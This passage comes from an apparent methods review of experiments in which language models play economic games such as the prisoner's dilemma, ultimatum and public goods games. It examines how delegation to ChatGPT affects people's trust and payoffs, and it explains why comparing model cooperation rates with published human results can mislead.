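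| Cooperates in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% | Raises it by 10 or lowers it by 2 |
| Chooses the most popular planet | 69% | 60% | Raises it by 6 if the other does too |
| Points offered in the ultimatum game | 4.81 | 4.53 | None if accepted |
| Lowest offer accepted | 4.12 | 4.17 | Lowers it by 10 if it causes a rejection |

People were less generous and less trusting towards ChatGPT than towards a person in all five games, even though a real person received ChatGPT's earnings. When they did not know which they faced, they behaved much as they did towards a person. Dvorak and colleagues infer that disclosing the use of AI can do harm if people distrust it. That may be right, but the way the question was asked could also contribute to the difference. People who knew whom they faced had to give one answer for a person and one for ChatGPT, which invites them to treat the two differently, while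 the others gave only one answer. A group that knew it faced ChatGPT and never had to consider a human partner would be a better test.

### What the welfare index adds up

To combine these results, the researchers convert each decision to a scale from 0 to 1 and take the average:

index = (offer/5 + lowest accepted offer/5 + trust + return/6 + prisoner's dilemma + stag hunt + planet) / 7

The trust, cooperation and planet terms are 1 if the player makes the choice shown in the table and 0 otherwise. Offers and acceptance thresholds above 5 count as 5. In the main test, the index was 0.69 for decisions towards people and 0.65 for decisions towards ChatGPT (p < 0.001). The 2024 preprint called it a welfare index, while the published article calls it a payoff index.

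Neither name fits perfectly, because the index counts a higher acceptance threshold as a gain. In a single game, someone who demands more is more likely to reject an offer and leave both players with nothing. In the preprint, Dvorak and colleagues argue that such demands benefit people in the long run by upholding a norm of fairness. They acknowledge that this assumption is debatable, so they also calculated the index without the ultimatum game, and it was still significantly lower towards ChatGPT. Counting the threshold as a loss made the difference larger.

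This choice matters so little because the threshold hardly changed, as the averages in the table show. The threshold therefore contributes almost nothing to the difference between the two index values, which is about 0.06 for the combined data and about 0.075 without the ultimatum game.

More seriously, the index mixes transfers with losses. Returning fewer points in the trust game lowers the index but leaves the two players' total unchanged, whereas failing to meet in the stag hunt can reduce that total by 10 points. Because the index weights every decision equally whatever the stakes, a fall of 0.04 does not correspond to any particular amount of money.

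### Who gained and who lost?

The preprint also estimated that payoffs fell by 6%. The researchers calculated this by matching pairs of people as if both were facing ChatGPT and comparing them with pairs who both knew they were facing a person. This isolates the human reaction but leaves out ChatGPT's own moves. The published article includes those moves, and its results differ. When ChatGPT took part, average payoffs rose in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the ultimatum game, but fell in the coordination game, where ChatGPT rarely chose the most popular planet.

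ChatGPT always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, so the published cooperation rates are enough to estimate what each side would earn.

| Prisoner's dilemma, expected points | Person represented | Counterpart | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, each cooperating 56% of the time | 4.37 | 4.37 | 8.73 |
| ChatGPT decides, counterpart cooperates 56% of the time | 3.24 | 6.32 | 9.56 |
| ChatGPT decides, counterpart cooperates 49% of the time | 2.96 | 6.53 | 9.49 |

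Delegation raises the joint payoff, but it lowers the expected earnings of the person represented by almost a third and raises the counterpart's by about half. Most of the person's loss comes from ChatGPT's unconditional cooperation. The counterpart also cooperates less, which lowers the person's earnings by another 0.28 points. Of these, 0.21 go to the counterpart and only 0.07 go to neither player.

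Petrova (2026) writes in a press account, *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, that people's reactions led to "worse outcomes for everyone involved". In the prisoner's dilemma, however, people facing ChatGPT did better than they would have against a person, partly because they trusted it less.

When people could choose, they delegated 38% of decisions if the counterpart would know and 41% if the counterpart would not. They may have delegated to avoid writing the short justification required for decisions they made themselves, rather than because they expected ChatGPT to earn them more. Participants never saw how ChatGPT had played, so they could not learn that it would always cooperate. The experiment used a version of ChatGPT from January 2023, and a newer model might serve its user better and the counterpart worse.

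### What people consider appropriate from a delegate

Counterparts may object to a delegate's decision even when it costs them nothing extra. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, studied such judgements in two preregistered experiments with 2,658 people. Participants rated how socially appropriate a decision was and could earn a bonus by matching the most common answer. The ratings therefore measure what people believe others consider appropriate, which is the researchers' definition of a social norm.

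The first experiment used the dictator game, in which one person divides £10 and the other has no say. Some of the 1,153 British participants judged splits made by a person, and the others judged splits made by a language model to which a person had delegated the task. Both groups rated an equal split as the most appropriate. But participants rated eight of the eleven possible splits, those giving the recipient £7 or less, as less appropriate when the model made them.

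The four possible ratings ran from −1 to 1 in steps of two thirds, and the differences were between 0.10 and 0.21, less than a third of a step. Even the equal split was rated 0.20 lower when the model chose it, which a payoff measure would miss because the recipient gets £5 either way. People may have objected to the delegation itself, but that would not explain why very generous splits received similar ratings whether a person or the model chose them.

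The second experiment asked 1,505 Americans about rejecting offers in the ultimatum game. Participants considered it more appropriate to reject an offer from a model than from a person, but the differences were significant only for offers that gave the responder more than half. They considered it about equally appropriate to reject a low offer from a model or a person. This doesn't fit easily with the idea that people are especially outraged by a machine's unfair offers.

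Niszczota and Antoniou found no significant difference between participants' ratings of rejections made by a model on someone's behalf and those made by a person (p = 0.17). They conclude that people do not oppose machines enforcing fairness. That conclusion is somewhat uncertain for the lowest offers, where participants rated the model's rejections up to 0.11 lower than a person's, though none of these differences remained significant after correction for testing eleven offers. Participants also judged only hypothetical decisions, so the experiment cannot show whether someone who lost money because another person's model rejected their offer would be as tolerant.

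## Can models' play be compared with published human results?

Many studies of language models in games recruit no people at all. The researchers have models play each other or a program, and set the cooperation rates beside those of a human experiment that someone else published years earlier. This is cheap, and the older experiment may have had more participants than a new study could afford. But the two experiments can differ in many ways apart from who played, and any of these could explain a difference in the rates. At least five things should match:

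- the payoffs
- the horizon, meaning how many rounds the players expect
- the information players have about their partner and about earlier rounds
- the partner's behaviour, because players respond to it
- the summary statistic, because a first-round rate and an average over all rounds measure different things

The length of a match and what people know about their partner affect how they play, even when the partner is a fixed program. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against a program designed to earn more than they did. They cooperated with it more when they knew it was a computer and the match lasted 500 rounds than when the match lasted 60 rounds or they did not know it was a computer. A human cooperation rate from one of these conditions would be the wrong benchmark for a model tested in another.

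Wording alone can also create a mismatch between models and people. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* took its payoffs and treatments from a human experiment by Dal Bó (2005). One treatment was a game of exactly one round, and another had a zero chance of continuing after each round, which makes it the same game. People cooperated 10.3% of the time under the first description and 9.2% under the second. The six models together cooperated 16.2% and 33.3% of the time, so how closely they match people depends on which description the researchers use.

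### One run against ninety people

Gao and Raffo used the same payoffs (4, 3, 1 and 0) and number of rounds (100) as their human benchmark, *Inferring strategies from observations in long iterated Prisoner's dilemma experiments* (Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues, 2022). In that experiment, 92 people kept the same partner and 96 changed partners. The next table shows the human averages and three of the five models.

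| Player | Cooperation, fixed partner | Cooperation, changing partners | Points, fixed | Points, changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 56.1% | 28.5% | 212 | 157 |
| Phi Mini MoE | 28.0% | 50.0% | 177 | 248 |
| Gemma 7B | 93% | 88% | 289 | 270 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 300 | 300 |

Each model played one series of 100 rounds in each condition. Gao and Raffo report no statistical tests and leave repeated runs to future work. An early defection can affect everything that follows, so the rounds are not independent observations. A second run of Phi, whose cooperation fluctuated most, might have produced quite different figures.

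The human average combines 46 pairs and doesn't show how much they varied. Some may have cooperated almost all the time and others hardly at all. Gemma's 93% is well above the average, but it could still be an ordinary result for a human pair. To find out, Gao and Raffo would have to compare many runs of Gemma with the rates of the individual pairs.

Qwen's result is more convincing, since it cooperated 200 times out of 200. But its score of 300 points means that its partner also cooperated in every round, so we cannot tell from these runs how Qwen would respond to a defection.

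The condition with changing partners is harder to compare, because the model's partner did not really change. Gao and Raffo told the model that it would, but had it play against an agent with no memory. The points show how cooperative that agent was. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating always costs a player 1 point and gives the partner 3. If a is the player's cooperation rate and b the partner's, the player earns

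points over 100 rounds = 100 × (1 − a + 3b).

Phi scored 248 points and cooperated in 50% of rounds, which implies that its partner cooperated in 66% of rounds. For people with changing partners, partners cooperated in only 28.5% of rounds, so these people had much more reason to become wary. Therefore, when Phi's cooperation rose from 28% to 50% and people's fell from 56.1% to 28.5%, they were not responding to the same change.

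The human payoffs add no new evidence because the formula derives them from the human cooperation rates. When people play each other, a and b have the same average, so the average score is 100 × (1 + 2a). This gives 212 and 157 points, which match the human scores in the table. Comparing the models with these scores therefore uses the human cooperation rates a second time.

With a fixed partner, Phi cooperated 28.0% of the time, half the rate of people with fixed partners and close only to the human rate with changing partners. Gao and Raffo nevertheless describe it as relatively close to the human rate. In their study, Qwen, Gemma and Falcon (another small model) cooperated in more than 87% of rounds in both conditions, but the study cannot establish how far any of the five models is from the range of human behaviour.

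### What a matching average can hide

In the invented study of twelve people, model A cooperated in 70% of rounds. Suppose people in a published experiment had cooperated at the same rate. The next table gives two invented histories of model A's six matches, each consistent with all the earlier totals.

| History (invented data) | Model's rate in each match | Model's rate in round 10 | Model cooperates after person cooperated | Model cooperates after person defected |
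|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six matches break down late | 70% in all six | 0% | 36 of 42 | 0 of 12 |
| Three matches never break down, three do so early | 100% in three, 40% in three | 50% | 36 of 39 | 0 of 15 |

The model responds to people in much the same way in both histories, but the matches develop differently. The published human average could also have come from either history or from neither, so the matching 70% would be only weak evidence that model A plays like a person.

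Averaging over different models also creates a false match with human results. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, the six models cooperated 37.8% of the time on average when the game had a 75% chance of continuing, which is almost exactly the human rate.

| Chance of another round | People | Six models together | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.2% | 33.3% | 0% and 100% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 38.4% | 1.6% and 100% |
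| 75% | 37.6% | 37.8% | 0.8% and 98.7% |

People cooperated more as the chance of another round rose from 50% to 75%, while the models' combined cooperation rate hardly changed. Cooperation also varied widely between models. DeepSeek-R1 almost never cooperated, while Claude 3.5 almost always did.

### The same start but a different path

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) compared twelve small open models with published human results from several games. In the public goods game, four copies of a model each received 20 points per round for ten rounds, and every point in the pot returned 0.4 points to each player. Human groups typically contribute about half their points in the first round and 15% in the last.

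Before running the models, Bin Tareaf set a margin of 10 percentage points around each of these values. A model counted as matching a human value only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference between them lay within that margin. This is stricter than checking that the difference is not significant, because a study can miss a real difference if it collects too little data. Eleven models had enough runs for the test, usually 30 each.

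Eight of the eleven matched the human value in the first round, and none did in the tenth.

| Player | Contribution in round 1 | Contribution in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Human benchmark | 50% | 15% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 50% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 97% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15% | 0% |

Of the eight models whose first-round contributions were like people's, seven increased their contributions and one did not change them. Only Qwen3-32B reduced its contributions as people do, but it started so low that it failed the first-round test. A comparison of first rounds alone would have ranked it among the models least like people.

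The first round is easier to match because players have nothing to respond to yet, and giving half is an obvious compromise. The later decline depends on how players react to each other. Many people contribute only if others do, so a few low contributions can lead others to give less. When Bin Tareaf ran a simple program based on this rule, its contributions fell from 48% to 7%.

Bin Tareaf's results for the prisoner's dilemma are weaker evidence. None of the 12 models fell within the human range of 20% to 50% cooperation. Ten cooperated in at least 73% of rounds and the other two in at most 7%. But the range comes from average rates across many studies, which did not all use the same payoffs and number of rounds. People with fixed partners in the experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues cooperated in 56.1% of rounds, which is also outside the range. A basic learning program that favors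 moves that have worked well before was inside it, at 42%.

### Similar groups made of different individuals

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a group of language models can resemble a group of people even when its members do not behave like individual people. It repeated a large human experiment in which each player chose one move per round and played it against all their neighbours in a network. One network was a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbours each.

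Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tried nine models on the grid and continued with the one whose cooperation rate was closest to the human rate, a version of Meta's Llama 4. Its resemblance to the human average is partly a result of that selection. As in the human groups, cooperation fell in the early rounds and then settled. Even the collective match was only approximate, with an overall cooperation rate on the grid of 29%, compared with 37% for people.

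On the grid, the models' cooperation rates varied much less from player to player than people's did, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points compared with 17. The spread was similar on the uneven network, at 15 points for models and 16 for people, but the models again varied less than people when the researchers changed everyone's neighbours after each round.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also compared the human players with hypothetical players who each cooperated at random, with a probability equal to the average human cooperation rate. On the uneven network with fixed neighbours, these random players reproduced the distribution of individual human cooperation rates better than Llama 4 did. Starting from the correct average gave them an advantage, but the result still shows that Llama 4 captured little of the variation between people.

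The players' responses to their neighbours differed even more. On the grid, after a player had cooperated, the model's probability of cooperating again differed from the human probability in the same situation by an average of 39 percentage points. After a defection, the model became less likely to cooperate as more of its neighbours cooperated, the opposite of the human pattern. Twenty repetitions gave similar results, so the mismatch did not come from one unusual run. Replacing a fifth of the players with random ones reduced the gap after cooperation from 39 to 25 points.

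These differences matter most to researchers who want to predict the effect of a new rule. Two populations that behave similarly over time under the original rules can diverge when a new rule makes neighbours more cooperative, because their members respond differently to cooperation.

### Do the choices respond to payoffs?

Researchers can also change the payoffs and see whether models adjust as people do. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move. They used six sets of payoffs from a human experiment with 112 participants. As first movers, people cooperated 18% to 43% of the time, depending on the payoffs, while GPT-4o cooperated 94% to 100% of the time.

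A rate this high could not rise much, but it could have fallen, and GPT-4o's predictions gave it reason to defect in some cases. Lu and colleagues asked GPT-4o how often other players would cooperate. The next table shows what a first mover would expect to earn, based on GPT-4o's average answers.

| Payoffs T, R, P, S | Expected points from cooperating | Expected points from defecting | People cooperate | GPT-4o cooperates |
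|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 45, 15, 10 | 32 | 39 | 18% | 94% |
| 80, 75, 30, 20 | 57 | 47 | 43% | 98% |

A player with these expectations who cared only about points would defect in the first game and cooperate in the second. But GPT-4o cooperated in nearly every session of both games. Raising the stated value of a point from $0.50 to $5,000 did not change this.

As second mover, GPT-4o responded to the other player's move, cooperating 98% of the time after cooperation and 2% after defection. It also responded to payoffs in one version of the ultimatum game, where it accepted the lowest unequal offer in 54% of sessions and the other five unequal offers in at least 96%. "Insensitive to payoffs" is therefore a fair description of its play in this prisoner's dilemma, but not of its behaviour as a whole.

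Two smaller reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, hardly ever cooperated. Lu and colleagues regard their behaviour as sensitive to incentives. The models' behaviour is consistent with maximising points, but in the prisoner's dilemma a model that always defected without considering the payoffs would have produced the same result.

Changing a game's payoffs can also help detect whether a model is repeating a published result. Bin Tareaf altered the ultimatum game so that a player who rejected an offer received 40 points instead of nothing. Qwen3-32B rejected offers of up to 30 points but accepted 33 and 37, although rejecting them would have earned it more. In the ordinary game, people are usually said to reject offers below a third of the total, which is close to the model's limit. The model may have learned this threshold from texts about the experiment. If so, a match with human play under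 the original payoffs would have reflected memory of the published result.

### A successful replication

*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that a model can reproduce human choices. Its human data came from more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona, who played one-round games with R fixed at 10 and P at 5. T ranged from 5 to 15 and S from 0 to 10, which gives 121 games. Only some are prisoner's dilemmas, and in others cooperation is the best choice whatever the partner does.

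Llama 3.1 8B played each of the 121 games 20 times. Its cooperation rates had a correlation of 0.89 with the human rates, compared with 0.78 for the Nash equilibrium, the standard prediction for players who each maximise their own payoff. Llama's rates typically differed from the human rates by about 18 percentage points per game, while the equilibrium differed by about 31. Llama was not instructed to play as a particular kind of person. The other two models matched the human rates less closely, and Qwen 2.5 7B was closer to the equilibrium than to people.

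The match depended on how the researchers obtained the answers. When they asked for a single letter, Llama's choices looked almost random. They then asked for step-by-step reasoning and used Qwen to filter out answers with faulty logic or arithmetic. They chose the prompt wording that produced the most cooperation in games where S is at least as high as T. People also cooperated a lot in those games, so this choice built in part of the similarity. However, only 21 of the 121 games are of this kind, and Llama also reproduced the lower cooperation in games where T is greater than R.

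Cera Palatsi and colleagues claim a match only for the population as a whole. The original human study sorted participants into several types, including people who always cooperated and people who tried not to earn less than their partner. Llama's average could resemble the human average without its answers containing the same types. The games also had only one round, so the replication does not contradict the failures in repeated games. In Bin Tareaf's experiments, the same Llama model cooperated in 94% of rounds of a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

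Cera Palatsi and colleagues then had Llama play 320 new games with values of S and T up to 20, and preregistered an experiment to test the predictions on people, which they had not yet run. It would be a stronger test than the replication because no human results exist for Llama to have memorised or for researchers to have used when choosing the prompt.

The two theories' predictions differ clearly in some of the new games. The equilibrium cooperation rate is 65% when S is 20 and T is 18, and 57% when the two values are swapped. Llama's pattern instead implies frequent cooperation in the first game and much less in the second. Testing people on such pairs of games would be more informative than finding another high correlation across games that both theories predict well.

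### Which comparisons are informative?

Comparing averages can reveal a large mismatch if the games are the same and each model has played many times. To support the claim that a model plays like people, researchers need to compare the whole distribution of individual rates, how those rates change over rounds, and how players respond to their partner's last move. All three comparisons require the original human decisions, or at least more than a published mean. Montero-Porras and colleagues, for example, grouped their players by behaviour and estimated how each group responded to the previous round. Those groups would be a better benchmark for Gao and Raffo's models than the single figure of 56.1%.

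Of the three, responses to the last move are the hardest to match by accident. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, a human experiment from 2010, people who had just defected rarely cooperated in the next round, regardless of how many of their neighbours had cooperated. A model that went back to cooperating whenever its neighbours cooperated would be following a different rule, even if its overall cooperation rate were the same.

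Models playing copies of themselves may never reach the situations needed for this comparison. Qwen, for example, never stopped cooperating. Researchers can instead give the model written match histories from the human experiment and compare its next moves with what people did after the same histories.

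## What besides the model can change the measured rates?

A cooperation rate depends on the model, the prompt, the partner and the rules of the game. When rates differ between two models or studies, any of these may be the cause. A confound is something that differs between the compared conditions and could produce the difference in rates. The partner is the hardest confound to remove, because in a repeated game each player's moves depend on the other's.

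### One rule, two people

Suppose a model plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying its partner's last move. One person always cooperates. Another defects in the first round and then copies the model's last move.

| Ten rounds, payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 | Person always cooperates | Person defects once, then copies |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation | 100% | 0% |
| Model cooperates | 100% | 50% |
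| Model exploits person, per opportunity | 0 of 10 | 5 of 5 |
| Points to each player | 30 | 25 |

In the second match, the person exploits the model in round 1. In round 2, each copies the other's previous move, so the model exploits the person, and they keep alternating until the match ends. The model follows the same rule in both matches, but its conditional exploitation rate is 0% in the first and 100% in the second.

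The outcome totals can still rule out some explanations. A tit-for-tat player never exploits a partner more often than the partner exploits it, because it only defects after the partner defects. In the invented study of 12 people, model A exploited people six times and they exploited it six times, which is consistent with tit-for-tat. Model B exploited people 12 times and they exploited it six times, so it can't have played tit-for-tat. But the two models could still share some other rule, such as one that sometimes defects unprovoked.

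Mutual dependence can also magnify small differences. Suppose a model cooperates with probability p after its partner cooperated and q after its partner defected, and let s = p − q measure how strongly it responds. Let q′ and s′ be the same quantities for the person. Over a long match, the model's cooperation rate settles at

x = (q + s q′) / (1 − s s′).

If a model and a person each cooperate 90% of the time after the other cooperates and 10% of the time after the other defects, the model's cooperation rate is 50%. A model that is five points more cooperative in each situation (95% and 15%) has a rate of 64% with a person who follows the same rule as before. If the person ignored the model's moves, the difference between the two models would stay at five points.

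A few unusual partners can change how often the other players cooperate. In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) had 104 copies of a model play five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. Copies of GPT-5.5 cooperated 95.4% of the time. When the researchers instructed five copies to defect persistently, the overall rate fell to 83.0%. The defectors' own choices account for less than half of that fall. If they never cooperated and played about as many games as the rest, the other 99 copies cooperated roughly 87% of the time, eight points less than before, although their model and instructions hadn't changed.

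Researchers can expose this confound by reporting how often each model cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes, and how many times each outcome occurred. If two models respond similarly to each outcome but have different overall cooperation rates, they probably played different partners or had different first rounds.

### What scripted partners solve and what they give up

A partner with a fixed sequence of moves breaks the dependence in one direction, since nothing the model does can change them.

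Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, show how much the choice between scripted and live partners matters. They gave four models a short description of a strategic player who looks for exploitable patterns, formatted as prose, a bulleted list or a small table with nearly the same words. Each model then played ten-round matches against four scripts (tit-for-tat, random moves, always cooperating and always defecting) and against a copy of itself, with 30 runs per condition. The next table shows the change in cooperation in percentage points, ignoring its direction.

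| Model | List instead of prose: scripts | List instead of prose: copy | Table instead of prose: scripts | Table instead of prose: copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

With the list, GPT-5.2's cooperation with its copy fell from 98.2% to 23.0%, a much larger change than against the scripts. With the table, however, a change of 59 points against scripts almost disappeared when GPT-5.2 played its copy. A likely reason is that play between two copies that both start by cooperating never reveals how either would respond to defection. A study with only live partners would therefore have missed the table's effect against scripts, and one with only scripts would have underestimated the effect of the list.

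Scripts can't show how a real person would respond to the model, so they can't be used to measure how much people would earn with it. A fixed sequence of moves also gives a payoff-maximising model a reason to defect, because defecting earns more in every round if the model can't affect its partner's next move. A model that infers from the history that its moves have no effect may cooperate less than it would with a person who could retaliate.

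The best design for the invented study would therefore have models A and B play matches with people, to measure what happens to those people, and also give both models the same written match histories, to find out whether the models respond differently.

### What people believe about AI

People may change how they play merely because AI might be involved. In *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) had people play a public goods game and a weakest-link game for real money. The participants they studied could not use AI, but the researchers varied whether other group members could consult it. Participants who knew that others might consult AI contributed less to the public good and chose lower effort in the weakest-link game.

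They also expected others to contribute less, considered lower contributions appropriate and felt more distant from the others. The share of people willing to contribute if others did stayed about the same. This suggests that people responded to others as before but started with lower expectations. In a repeated game, such expectations could also reduce the model's cooperation, which would make the model look less cooperative in the outcome table.

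People sometimes expect a machine to be cooperative. In a beauty contest, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to a given fraction of the average, such as two thirds. If everyone reasons this through, they all choose zero. In a 2025 experiment, Barak and Costa-Gomes found that people chose lower numbers against language models than against other people, mainly because more of them chose zero. Those who chose zero said they expected the models to reason well and, more surprisingly, to be cooperative. The effect of expecting good reasoning could depend on the game. It could lower cooperation in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, where good reasoning leads to defection.

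Researchers can check for differences in belief by asking people, before the first move, how often they expect their partner to cooperate. A model can't have caused a difference between groups at that point. But the question may influence play, so it is safer to ask only a random half of each group and compare how the two halves play.

### Order, endings, comprehension and recruitment

People who play more than one match can learn from the first. Suppose everyone plays model A before model B, the true rate of cooperation is higher with A by d, and learning raises cooperation by l from the first match to the second. The study will then measure a difference of d − l. With the reverse order it will measure d + l, so averaging equal numbers of both orders gives d. This works only if learning is the same in both orders. Someone whom model B has just exploited may treat model A worse, and averaging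 will not remove that effect. Comparing the average with the difference in first matches alone will reveal it, but the first matches are only half the data.

Match length changes a rate even when behaviour is the same. Two players who cooperate until the last round and then both defect have a mutual-cooperation rate of 80% in a five-round match, 90% in ten rounds and 98% in fifty. Reporting the rate for each round shows this effect. If two groups in ten-round matches have the same rates in rounds one to nine and differ only in the last, the study has found a difference in end-game play.

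When people misunderstand the payoffs, their choices can look like a response to the model. Suppose people who understand the game cooperate in 70% of rounds and people who misunderstand it choose at random. If everyone playing with model A understood the game but two of the six people playing with model B did not, the expected cooperation rate would be 70% with model A and 63% with model B. Researchers can check for this by giving a quiz before people learn which model they will face and reporting the errors for each group. Dropping people who fail a quiz given after assignment is riskier, because the two groups' instructions may differ in difficulty.

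Stakes have a limited effect, at least at the sums laboratories usually pay. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) describes their effects on people in earlier research as usually modest, and dependent on the task and on whether the stakes are large relative to income. A study can test for an effect of stakes by paying a random part of each group more per point.

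Who takes part may matter more. Karpus and colleagues compared participants in Japan and the United States in 2025 and found that the Americans cooperated less with artificial agents than with humans, while the Japanese participants treated the two much alike. The same software could therefore produce a machine penalty in an American laboratory but not in a Japanese one. When experiments compare a group from one place with a group from another, as those in China and Britain did, a difference between the groups may come from the participants rather than the conditions. Randomly assigning people to conditions within each site removes this problem, and reporting each site's results separately shows whether the effect holds across sites.

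### How the game is worded

Ye and colleagues also changed how the game was described but kept the payoffs, the goal of maximising points and the strategic persona the same. The standard version named the repeated prisoner's dilemma and called the moves "Cooperate" and "Defect". The moralised version left out the game's name and described the moves as cooperating fairly with the other person or exploiting them for personal gain. A third version described the moves in terms of risk. The table shows how the moralised and risk versions changed cooperation between two copies of a model, compared with the standard version.

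| Model | Moralised wording | Risk wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +19.3 points | +4.7 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.8 points | +3.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −9.0 points | −7.5 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +2.2 points | −6.7 points |

Moralised wording significantly raised cooperation for GPT-5.2 and, slightly, for DeepSeek. Gemini's cooperation fell, but not significantly, so the true effect could be close to zero. Going by the measured rates, the change in wording alone raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 28 points relative to Gemini's. A ranking of models based on one wording could easily change under another.

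The cause of GPT-5.2's increase is less clear. Naming exploitation may discourage it, but mentioning another "person" may do so too, and leaving out the game's famous name may make the model less likely to draw on textbook advice. Testing the name, the labels and the partner's description separately would show which of them affect the rate. The risk wording complicates this further because it describes cooperation as "safer" and defection as "riskier". Defection is actually safer with these payoffs, since a defector gets at least 1 point and a cooperator can get nothing.

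GPT-5.2's cooperation rate also differed between experiments that should have been similar. It rose 19.3 points from its level with the standard wording, so that level was at most 80.7%. In the comparison of persona formats, the same model with the same prose persona reached 98.2%. Either the prompts differed in some other way, or the rate varied widely between batches of runs. In both cases, a single figure for GPT-5.2's cooperation would be misleading.

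Neutral labels such as A and B avoid moral language but can introduce a preference for whichever option comes first. Researchers can detect this by swapping the labels and the order in half the matches. To test whether a model is relying on familiarity with the game, they can change the payoffs, as Bin Tareaf did in the ultimatum game. If a model still defects when the new payoffs make cooperation the better move whatever the partner does, it is probably responding to the game's story rather than the payoffs.

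### The goal and the opponent's name

Most of these prompts state a goal, and changing that goal can reverse the effect of another factor. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3, in a 20-round public goods game where each player could contribute up to 10 points per round. The researchers told the models that they were facing either "another AI agent" or, falsely, themselves.

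When both players were told to prioritise collective welfare, GPT-4o contributed 2.3 points less per round if it was also told it was playing against itself. But when both were told to maximise their own payoff, it contributed 3.0 points more. If one study had used only the first goal and another only the second, they would have reached opposite conclusions.

Long and Teplica then ran the experiment again with a reworded prompt. They stopped repeating the rules and the opponent's name each round and stopped asking for reasoning before each contribution. GPT-4o's two differences shrank to 0.5 points less and 0.1 points more. Under the selfish goal, Qwen3's difference changed from 2.6 points more to 0.6 points less. The reminders may have affected the first result, since Claude Sonnet 4 had remarked in one game that it was receiving the seventh reminder. The first result was fragile, but the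 second experiment changed several things at once, so the reason is unclear.

To check whether a treatment's effect depends on the goal, researchers can run every combination of goal and treatment. If the effect of an opponent's name changes sign with the goal, they should report the two effects separately, because the average would describe neither.

### Payoff size and language

In standard game theory, multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change the best move. It also doesn't change the threshold for sustaining cooperation, (T − R)/(T − P), because the multiplier cancels out. If a model plays differently after the change, the cause must be how it processes the digits or a trade-off between the payoffs and something else, such as the story around the game.

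Han and colleagues tested this with ten multipliers from 0.01 to 1,000, five languages and five models, each playing against itself. They ran 10,000 ten-round matches and presented the game as a criminal interrogation in which players were supposed to minimise their penalties. At the basic scale, each player received a penalty of 2 for mutual cooperation and 6 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the cooperator received a penalty of 10 and the defector received none.

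Cooperation changed substantially with the multiplier, often in opposite directions for different models, so averaging over models hid much of the effect. The effect of a persona also depended on the multiplier. At the smallest multipliers, where no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish than when it called them cooperative. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did the opposite at larger multipliers. The story may partly explain these results, since a "cooperative" suspect is normally one who helps the police, but that alone would not explain why the multiplier matters.

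High cooperation in Arabic and Chinese could result from a faulty instruction. The prompts in those two languages listed penalties but told the model to maximise its reward. A model that mistook the penalties for rewards would always do better by cooperating, which would give it 10 instead of 6 against a defector and 2 instead of 0 against a cooperator. Han and colleagues kept the prompts identical to those of an earlier study and rightly treat the five languages as five different stimuli, since comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of language itself.

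Researchers can test the effect of payoff size by rerunning the experiment with all payoffs multiplied by ten, and again with them multiplied by a tenth. To check a translated prompt, they can have a second translator translate it back, and they can ask the model which of the four outcomes is best for it. A wrong answer would show that the model's moves don't mean what the researchers assumed in the outcome table.

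### How much of the past the model sees

Unlike a person, who remembers earlier rounds imperfectly, a model has whatever record of them its prompt contains. *CoopShift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) varied the length of that record for seven families of open models. From each family, it tested a base version trained on general text, a version fine-tuned on example replies, and an "aligned" version trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played 200 rounds, seeing either the last two rounds or the last forty.

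| Version | Change in cooperation with the longer record | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Base | −1.2 points | −4.8 to 2.5 |
| Fine-tuned | −8.1 points | −13.2 to −3.1 |
| Aligned | −10.9 points | −16.9 to −5.0 |

These are averages over six games with two moves each, and the intervals come from the variation between the seven families. For comparison, cutting each player's return per contributed token from 0.8 to 0.4 lowered the aligned models' contributions in the public goods game by about 11 points. A choice that many researchers would treat as a technical setting therefore had, on average, about as large an effect as this major change in incentives.

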